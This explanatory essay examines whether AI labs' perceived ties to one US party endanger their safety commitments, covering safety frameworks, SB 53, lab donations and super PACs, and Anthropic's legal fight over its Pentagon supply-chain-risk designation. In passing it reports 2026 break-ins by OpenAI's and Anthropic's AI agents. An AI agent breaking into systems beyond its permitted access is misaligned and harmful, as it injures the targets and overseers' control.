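# Partisan alignment of AI labs as a risk to safety commitments

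## The argument, and the background it needs

Partisan alignment of AI labs means that a company developing artificial intelligence is, or is seen as, attached to one political party. This differs from "alignment" in the technical sense, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A lab can become attached to a party through its donations, hires, policy positions, government contracts or the political slant of its models. The worry is that the other party will punish the lab when it takes power, and that the punishment, or the fear of it, will weaken the lab's safety commitments.

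A contract from early 2026 illustrates the problem. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to supply models to the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) and ruled out certain uses, including mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said that if the government changes the law, the department must still keep to current standards, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The blogger drew337494 quoted this answer in *Perfectly Transparent* and was unsure of it. Limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons would have to hold for decades, and they do little good if they last for only one administration. But American voters can replace the House of Representatives every two years and the president every four, and the winners gain the power to reward or hurt the company.

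Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This legal definition already excludes some models that are at the frontier in the ordinary sense. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported that most Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's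 Shortform*, Kaplan's count includes the later stages of training, as the law's does. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

### Four kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a lab's public promise to limit, test or withhold its models for safety reasons. There are four kinds, which differ most in who can end them.

A published safety framework sets out, on a lab's own authority, which dangers the lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Anthropic's policy used if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. As the research institute GovAI recounted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,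 the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not do this in time. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, making nine in under three years. Some revisions tightened the policy. One from April 2026 lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its shareholders, approve the choice of outside reviewers. However, a lab can still rewrite its framework at will.

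Usage restrictions are contract terms or policies that forbid customers from using a model in certain ways. OpenAI (2026) named three in connection with its Department of War agreement: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company called its limits more enforceable than those in earlier agreements because the models run only in the cloud, under OpenAI's own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The news site Transformer, in *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, said the protections were likely to be ineffective at best. Usage restrictions need the customer's consent. A government customer that objects to them can do more than stop buying, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon over two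 excluded uses.

Pledges to a government are promises that a lab makes to officials and that are not backed by law. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made such pledges to President Joe Biden. The White House announced them in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* and set out their eight points in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour before major releases, to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to publish their test findings. They intended the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The document provides no penalty for a company that stops, and the Biden administration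 left office eighteen months later. Companies have continued to make voluntary agreements under the Trump administration. In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported in *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such arrangements.

A lab must comply with duties set by statute whether it wants to or not. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits false statements about compliance and imposes civil penalties for violations. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Trust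 but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the design as a way to gather evidence, in which the state trusts companies to choose how they manage risk and gives public bodies the means to check on it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right think tank AEI, also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

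A law like California's SB 53 protects less than it may seem to. SB 53 lets a company weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it does little to support a lab that wants to restrict military use of its models.

### The calendar, and who can do what

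Biden, a Democrat, was president until January 2025. Donald Trump, a Republican, has held the office since then, with Republican majorities in Congress for two years. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats according to the Associated Press' *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026). The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The next presidential term begins in January 2029 with a new president, because the Constitution bars Trump from another term. A change of control here means the presidency or a chamber of Congress passing from one party to the other. The oldest of the commitments described above dates from the summer of 2023, so none has yet lasted as long as a presidential term, which is one reason to look at industries with a longer record.

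A president directs the federal agencies, sets conditions for federal purchasing and can veto bills. Trump has used an executive order to limit the government's purchases of language models to those that show "ideological neutrality". According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the order spells out that phrase with a broad list of suspect concepts. A president can also ask companies to act without ordering them to. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI in June to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages. A directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to some of its newest models.

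Agencies sign and cancel contracts, control exports, review mergers and bring lawsuits. The Department of War can also designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that the supplier endangers national security, which bars it from some or all defence work. Much of this happens under rules the agencies write for themselves. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* points out that Congress has passed no law on AI in national security, so the limits on autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change.

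Congress can fill such gaps by legislating, but it needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. It has more freedom in using its other powers. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) lists what the Democrats gained in November: a say over the twelve annual spending bills, the Senate's power to reject nominees, and committees that can investigate, which they plan to use from January 2027. States can pass their own laws, sue, and choose what to buy. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered recommendations in September 2026 on compulsory outside verification and on kill switches for AI models. It also notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. A lab can therefore face different demands from one party in Washington and the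 other in Sacramento.

The 2026 election changed only who holds the powers of Congress. Until 2029, the Trump administration keeps the powers that work fastest, which are contracts, designations and requests to delay a release.

### Five premises

Early in Trump's second term, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, made nearly the whole argument in *The Real Sycophancy Problem*. Leicht observed that policy organisations, including AI developers, had fitted their message to the Biden years and were now hurrying to sound Republican. Leicht expected this to fail because Republicans would see through the change and Democrats would remember it, in a political climate that rewards undoing the other side's policies and disadvantaging its loyalists. Leicht thought an organisation with a less partisan position would survive changes of power better, but conceded that someone who believes only the next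 few years of AI policy matter could reasonably dismiss most of this argument.

Leicht's subject was influence over policy. To get from there to the labs' own safety commitments takes a longer argument, with five premises:

1. Labs come to be seen as belonging to one party.
2. Governments hold discretionary powers over them, meaning legal powers that officials may use or withhold with little constraint.
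3. Officials use these powers along party lines, and a change of control reverses the targets.
4. This use, or the expectation of it, weakens the labs' safety commitments.
5. Neutrality between the parties would lower the risk at acceptable cost.

The first four premises together describe the danger, and the fifth offers a remedy. Each can be true even if the next is false. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, granted the ones before it, should give all five together about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). These numbers only illustrate why it is not enough for every step to sound likely.

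A newspaper that endorses candidates makes its party known, but officials have little power over it if it needs no licence and sells nothing to the state. They have more power over frontier labs, because several sell to the Pentagon and all want to release models that worry security officials. A government can also have power over a company but little discretion in how to use it. SB 53, for example, applies to every developer above its computing and revenue thresholds, whatever the politics of its executives.

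Where officials do have discretion, they may use it for reasons unrelated to party. The White House held back models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected in public. The Center for AI Safety cites a *New York Times* report that the administration gave up its hands-off position because Anthropic's Mythos model could speed up complex cyberattacks. Fear of hacking explains the restrictions on both companies at least as well as favouritism does. A change of party control also need not change which labs are targeted, because a lab that both parties distrust can't count on better treatment from the next administration. In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that both Democrats and Trump's conservative supporters blamed the president's ties to the tech industry for a weak response to break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents.

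Partisan pressure can be real and still change little. Researchers at Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, five of them mainstream, and compared the answers with results from 2024 to see whether the models had followed the political shift in Washington. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had moved noticeably to the right. The other mainstream models still leaned left when they answered at all. Political slant is not a safety commitment, so this is evidence by analogy, but it does show companies leaving a product alone while the White House demanded changes.

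Commitments also weaken for other reasons. Anthropic gave three for rewriting its policy: tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, an "anti-regulatory political climate", and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive added a fourth, that competitors were "blazing ahead". Only the climate is political, and a general dislike of regulation differs from a threat against one company. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* links the industry's retreat from regulation to a shift in the centre of power. Its example is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called regulation "essential" before Congress and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. Altman testified in May 2023, so Biden was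 still president at the time of that lobbying.

Finally, even if the danger is entirely real, neutrality might not remove it. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to candidates or to super PACs, the committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections. OpenAI published this partly because its president, Greg Brockman, had personally backed the political group Leading the Future, and people mistook the group's views for the company's. A rule that covers only the company's money would not have prevented that confusion.

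The problem is harder if safety is itself a party cause. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described in 2024 how many on the right had come to see the guardrails on AI models as "woke" censorship. To people with that view, a lab that donated to nobody and stayed silent at every election would still look partisan for keeping its safety commitments. Opinion has moved since then, and by May 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was calling for international coordination on AI safety, while more than 60 of Trump's allies had signed a letter urging the government to vet all AI models before release.

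## How a lab comes to be seen as partisan

The argument starts from the claim that people come to see labs as belonging to one party. Testing that claim requires a stricter definition of "partisan" than the one used so far, because much of what labs do in politics looks partisan but isn't.

A lab is aligned with a party, in the strict sense, if it supports the party itself and would continue to do so even if the party changed its AI policy or lost office. A lab is perceived as aligned if officials or voters believe it has this kind of attachment. The danger to safety commitments depends mainly on the perception, because officials who want to punish a lab act on what they believe about it.

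Partisan alignment differs from holding a policy that one party happens to favour. A lab that wants compulsory safety testing may find most of its allies among Democrats, but its support depends on the policy, so a Republican who takes up testing can have it too. Partisan alignment also differs from seeking access to whoever governs. Brookings lists gestures that technology companies made to Trump in 2025, such as the plaque on a 24-karat gold base from Apple's Tim Cook and Amazon's $40 million licence fee for a documentary about Melania Trump. If these companies only wanted access, a Democratic president can expect similar gestures. A chatbot whose answers lean left may have picked this up from its training text, so the lean is weak evidence of whom its maker wants in power.

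These are hard to tell apart in practice. Nobody can observe what a lab would do if the parties swapped positions on AI, and the presidency has changed hands only once since the labs became politically important. Observers have to rely on clues, and political donations are among the better ones because US law requires campaign committees to disclose their donors.

### Gifts, hires and jobs

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reviewed federal election filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The largest gifts it found came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The couple gave $50 million, split evenly between Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports AI-friendly candidates, and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) described Brockman as MAGA Inc.'s largest donor of 2025.

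The MAGA Inc. gift comes closest to the strict definition, because the committee exists to support one politician and has no programme on AI. But Brockman may have given out of attachment to Trump's party or to win the goodwill of a president with three more years in office. Only his donations under a Democratic president could show which motive explains the gift.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $7,000 to the Democratic senator Mark Warner, who introduced a bill on AI security this year. Altman had also personally given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Inauguration gifts are weak evidence of partisanship, since large companies give them to presidents of both parties. The White House lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the donors to Trump's new ballroom. Those gifts are harder to excuse as routine, because no Democratic president has asked for anything similar.

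Anthropic's leaders and staff supported the same side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May 2026 to Public First, a super PAC network that favours stronger AI safeguards, and five employees gave it another $2.2 million. Forty-five employees gave a total of $254,000 directly to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress and had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. OpenAI's staff went against their president. Sixteen gave Bores a total of $86,000, and two gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future. Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but one engineer gave $250,000 of that.

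Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also gave nearly $300,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote an earlier California bill on AI labs and was running for Congress in San Francisco. A donor who wanted a Republican Congress with one AI expert in it could have made either gift, though the gifts look partisan at first because Bores and Wiener are both Democrats. Both ran in heavily Democratic districts, where the contest was largely over which Democrat would go to Washington. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a Democrat who also campaigned on AI safety.

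People also infer a lab's politics from its hires. Anthropic hired Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who both worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, worked in Bill Clinton's White House. Lehane also helped found Leading the Future, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The party an employee once worked for is therefore a poor guide to what they will do for a lab.

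Elon Musk went furthest by working for the Trump administration. He ran its cost-cutting drive in early 2025 while also owning xAI, so the lab's connection to the administration was obvious without checking election filings. He then fell out with the president, which showed how quickly such a connection can lose its value when it depends on a personal relationship.

### The super PACs and their election record

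The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Public First started some months later to counter it. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so neither is partisan by design.

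Anthropic gave Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policies it wanted to promote "aren't partisan" and noted that strategists from both parties ran the group. Anthropic's first gift made up about a quarter of what the group had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

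Accounts differ on what this money was for. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that it would back candidates. In July Anthropic (2026) stated that both donations were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The February announcement had not mentioned this limit. The limit may also matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

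Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had also formed a political action committee, AnthroPAC, which employees fund with at most $5,000 each per year and which gives to candidates of both parties. The company is hedging by cultivating both parties at once. OpenAI has no such committee.

The two networks spent most heavily in the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million, of which $21.3 million went to Bores's race. Leading the Future opposed Bores and Public First supported him, so the most expensive fight between the AI companies' allies was within the Democratic Party.

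The AI super PACs became much more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future, which was founded to stop regulation, put most of its autumn money into safe seats. Some of it went to Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. Spending on a likely winner who disagrees with the donor makes more sense as a way to gain access than as policy advocacy.

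Over the cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. The most they spent on a candidate in a competitive general-election race was more than $4 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races also lost. These losses may have had more to do with that year's politics than with the PACs, because opposition to data centres helped the Democrats win Congress, as Chow (2026) described in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

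Spending in individual races shows how far each side crossed party lines. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reports that Public First spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama, and $263,000 supporting Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator from Nebraska. Public First also backed Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who opposed barring states from passing AI laws, for governor of Tennessee. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost his seat to a Democrat. This record fits a group that chooses candidates by policy rather than party. But it supported Marques and Ricketts in their primaries, where the money could not hurt a Democrat, so a suspicious Republican might discount that support.

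Leading the Future had more trouble appearing bipartisan. In September 2026 about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party's leaders to refuse its money, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor who had helped fund the network, regretted doing so, according to an associate. Hashim and Irwin's explanation is that Leading the Future courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim expects it to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan, which would make it harder for anyone connected with the network to claim neutrality.

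### OpenAI and its president's money

OpenAI tried to distance itself from Leading the Future in a statement on 1 June 2026. It said that it had not funded any super PAC or candidate, that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI", and that it did not direct Leading the Future and could not see into its operations. Employees were free to give money and advice in a personal capacity.

Ten days later, Brockman told staff on the company's internal chat that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*). Leading the Future (LTF) had been expecting another $25 million from the couple that year. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from staff. So does Guardrails Alliance, though it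 has an interest in taking the credit.

The statement did little to change how people described the company. On 9 July, in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) still wrote of super PACs "backed by OpenAI", and in November White called Leading the Future "OpenAI- and Andreessen Horowitz-linked". Both descriptions had some basis, since OpenAI's president was among the network's largest donors and the company's head of global affairs had helped to start it. These ties give readers some reason to doubt that the company and the PAC were as separate as OpenAI suggested, even if the company itself gave no money.

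Some customers also reacted to Brockman's donations, which were personal and which OpenAI says it had no part in. In June, the organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott, announced that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. That figure is the campaign's own, and people who pledged may not have cancelled.

### Sacks, Amodei and "woke AI"

Anthropic came to be seen as partisan in a different way. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and asked companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was accusing Anthropic of trying to get the government to write rules that would serve it by burdening smaller rivals. Sacks also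 blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

At this point the complaint was economic, and a Democrat worried about monopolies could have made it. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts how it became partisan. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that praise from a man who had funded legal attacks on Trump was all anyone needed to know, and Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, agreed. Sacks then accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other AI regulations through Democratic-run states such as California.

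Sacks was referring to Anthropic's opposition to a clause in Trump's main budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and to its support for California's SB 53. The "woke" label had less basis, because SB 53 does not address political opinions in models' output.

Amodei replied with a long public statement that did not mention Sacks. It listed ways Anthropic had supported the administration: the company had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and joined a White House pledge on health care, and Amodei had attended an energy summit with the president in Pennsylvania. Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the largest developers. He answered the charge of bias by citing several studies that had found Anthropic's models no more slanted than others.

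The point about SB 53 is a good one, since a law meant to crush small companies would be unlikely to spare them. The list of compliments was less useful. 404 Media called it grovelling, and it did not win over the administration, as Trump was attacking Anthropic in similar terms by February 2026. Officials who suspect a company of opposing them have little reason to believe its praise for the president, because such praise is easy to give.

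### Three hard cases

OpenAI's staff and leaders give to opposite sides. By the strict definition the lab is not aligned with a party, because the company gives nothing and its people disagree. But the staff gifts in Mission Local's account come to about $600,000, and the Brockmans gave more than eighty times that. People judged the lab by the larger sum and the more senior donor. The staff did have another kind of influence. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees have power in the labour market because their talent is hard to replace. That may be why a few hundred thousand dollars and some angry messages could weigh against $25 million.

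Anthropic supported a state safety law that the president's party opposed. Under the definition this is a policy position, and Blackburn's opposition to a ban on state AI laws shows that a Republican could hold a similar one. But a Republican official would also see that the law came from a Democratic state, that Anthropic had hired from a Democratic White House, that a Democratic donor had spoken up for the company, and that its employees later gave to Democratic candidates. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but someone who sees them all may reasonably find party loyalty a simpler one, so a lab can look partisan to a fair-minded observer even if it has made no partisan decisions.

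The third case is a lab that praises every government in turn. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made safety pledges to Biden in 2023, and two years later Amodei was praising Trump's plan for AI. This is access-seeking, since the praise went to whoever held office, but it looks like partisan alignment for as long as one party governs. Brookings describes liberals' alarm at technology executives' closeness to Trump, although some of those executives had worked just as closely with Biden. When the next government arrives, the lab can only show that its loyalty was temporary, which gives that government little reason to trust it.

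### How far opponents assign the label

Events at Anthropic suggest that a lab can't avoid a party label just by behaving well. Sacks called its agenda partisan in October 2025, four months before its first gift to Public First Action and six months before it formed AnthroPAC. The evidence at that point was mostly Anthropic's policy positions and who else held them. The accusation may have encouraged the political giving that followed, because a company with enemies in the White House has more reason to fund allies elsewhere, though Anthropic said it gave because opponents of AI safeguards were already receiving large sums.

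Anthropic's deal with California is another example. In June 2026 the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a partnership to use the company's models in government. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes the deal as part of Newsom's effort to make California a testing ground for AI in the public sector. Newsom is one of Trump's best-known opponents, and Anthropic was by then in open conflict with the administration, so the deal meant much more politically than it would have a year earlier. Selling software to a state is otherwise ordinary business, and Anthropic had also been selling to Trump's Pentagon.

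Conduct explains more of the partisan label in OpenAI's case. Brockman gave $25 million to a pro-Trump committee. Critics had to treat the gift as the company's, which OpenAI has explicitly denied. Either party can also see OpenAI as aligned with the other, since a Democrat can point to Brockman's gifts and a Republican can point to the staff's gifts to Bores and Lehane's years with Clinton.

All these examples concern officials, campaign workers, journalists and activists, who follow politics closely. Ordinary voters may see the labs differently. Anthropic cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI", but that measures opinion of the government, not of the labs. Testing whether voters see the labs as partisan would require a poll that compared Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of each lab by name. The elections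 of November 2026 provide indirect evidence. Voters gave Congress to the Democrats and, on the same day, rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Many of them may dislike the whole industry without associating particular companies with a party. If so, a politician could win votes by being hard on any lab, including one that had supported the politician's own side.

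## When government action against a lab is retaliation

Retaliation is adverse government action that officials take because of a company's speech, associations or perceived allegiance, and not for the reason they give. Whether an act is retaliation therefore depends on the motive. An agency that cancels a contract is retaliating if it does so because the company's chief executive criticised the president, but not if it does so because the software failed.

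Ordinary regulation can harm a lab as much as retaliation does, but it works through general rules, such as the thresholds in SB 53. The difference shrinks as a rule gets narrower, because a legislature can write a definition that fits only one company without naming it.

A buyer that refuses a seller's terms is not retaliating. If the Pentagon wants to use a model for every lawful purpose and a lab won't sell on those terms, the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The lab loses money by keeping to its principles, but the Pentagon has only done what any customer may do. The Pentagon goes further than that if it also tries to stop others from buying from the lab.

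Legitimate oversight responds to something a company did. For example, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents in 2026 gave officials of either party good reason to ask questions. An inquiry becomes retaliation when officials pursue their critics for conduct they overlook in their allies.

Favouring a rival is harder to distinguish from retaliation, because helping one lab win a contract hurts the others that wanted it. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department of War on the day the department broke with Anthropic. But a lab that only loses a bid is no worse off than before, and it can still sell to other customers.

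### The legal test

Officials can use any of these to disguise retaliation, so courts need a way to find the motive behind an action that appears proper. In the United States, the test comes from the First Amendment, which protects speech from government punishment.

The Supreme Court set out the core of the test in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board refused to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle, because he had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress and had made obscene gestures at pupils. The Constitution protected the call to the radio station but not the gestures. The justices held that Doyle had to prove that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the board's decision. The board could still win by proving that it would have dropped him even without the call. Without this defence, a bad employee facing dismissal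 could protect his job by saying something controversial.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this protection to government contractors. The commissioners of a Kansas county had ended Keen Umbehr's contract to haul rubbish after he criticised them. The justices told lower courts to weigh the government's interests as a customer against the contractor's right to speak, a test called Pickering balancing after an earlier case about a teacher. They limited the ruling to firms that already do business with the government, so a lab bidding for its first federal contract has less certain protection.

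*O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), which the Court decided the same day, is closer to partisan alignment. A towing company lost its place on a city's list of contractors after its owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and supported the mayor's opponent. The Court held that the Constitution protects contractors from this kind of punishment too.

Officials can also hurt a company through its business partners. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such pressure would violate the First Amendment if the group could prove its accusation.

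Judge Rita Lin applied the current version of the test to Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It has four steps:

1. The company shows that it engaged in protected activity, such as speech on a public question.
2. It shows that the government's action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
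3. It shows that the protected activity was a substantial motive for the action.
4. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Proving that it could have done so is not enough.

### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Lin recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

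In autumn 2025 the Department of War wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts.

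Amodei negotiated for Anthropic by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, from December to March. Their emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the same topic in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. Hegseth said that the department wouldn't use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

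The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

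President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Department of War and others that relied on it up to six months to do so. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the designation and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

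Agencies began complying the same day. The personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252, after worrying in 2010 that foreign enemies could tamper with military computer systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The newer law, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is broader. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of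 War* (2026) explains that section 4713 applies to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system.

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because Congress requires disputes under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The company filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

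Anthropic won the first ruling in California. On 26 March, in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. She noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude and find another supplier. The question was whether the government had broken the law by going further. Under the president's ban, for example, the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website.

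The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges explained that they had weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a war, and concluded that the balance favored the department (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

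### Lin's finding of retaliation

In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic at each step of the test. The government argued that the case involved only a contract, not speech. Lin answered that Amodei was taking part in a public debate about the military's use of AI, and that speech remains protected even when it also concerns a negotiation. The government didn't dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary company from speaking.

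She relied mainly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had written of Anthropic's "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael dated his memo 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced the outcome.

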